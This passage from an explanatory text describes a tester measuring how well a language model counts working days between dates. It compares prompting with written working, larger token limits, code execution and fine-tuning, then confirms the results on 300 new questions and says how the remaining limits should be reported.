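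The tester then lets the model write out its working, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. It now gets 89 of the 90 short questions right, and 37 of the 90 long ones. About half of the wrong answers to the long questions stop in the middle of a count. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model gets 61 of the long questions right, but with 64,000 it gets only one more. In the answers that are still wrong, it typically skips a holiday or counts a week twice.

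When the model can run code, it gets 89 of the 90 long questions right. Without code, it gets 62 right, and fine-tuning on 500 worked solutions raises that only to 65. A different kind of training might do better, but the tester has reached the spending limit set at the start.

For the last step, the tester writes 300 new questions with different holidays, again half short and half long, and gives them to the original model with the best prompt. When the model writes out its working without using code, it gets 147 of the 150 short questions right and 98 of the 150 long ones, or 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 57 to 73. With code, it gets 148 of the long ones right.

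The tester can now report that the model calculates these dates reliably with code. Without code, it is reliable for counts of up to 20 working days but gets only about two-thirds of the long counts right, even after the tester tried ten new wordings, allowed it 64,000 tokens and fine-tuned it on 500 solutions. A prompt that raised accuracy on the long counts to 95 per cent without code would show that the tester had stopped searching too early.
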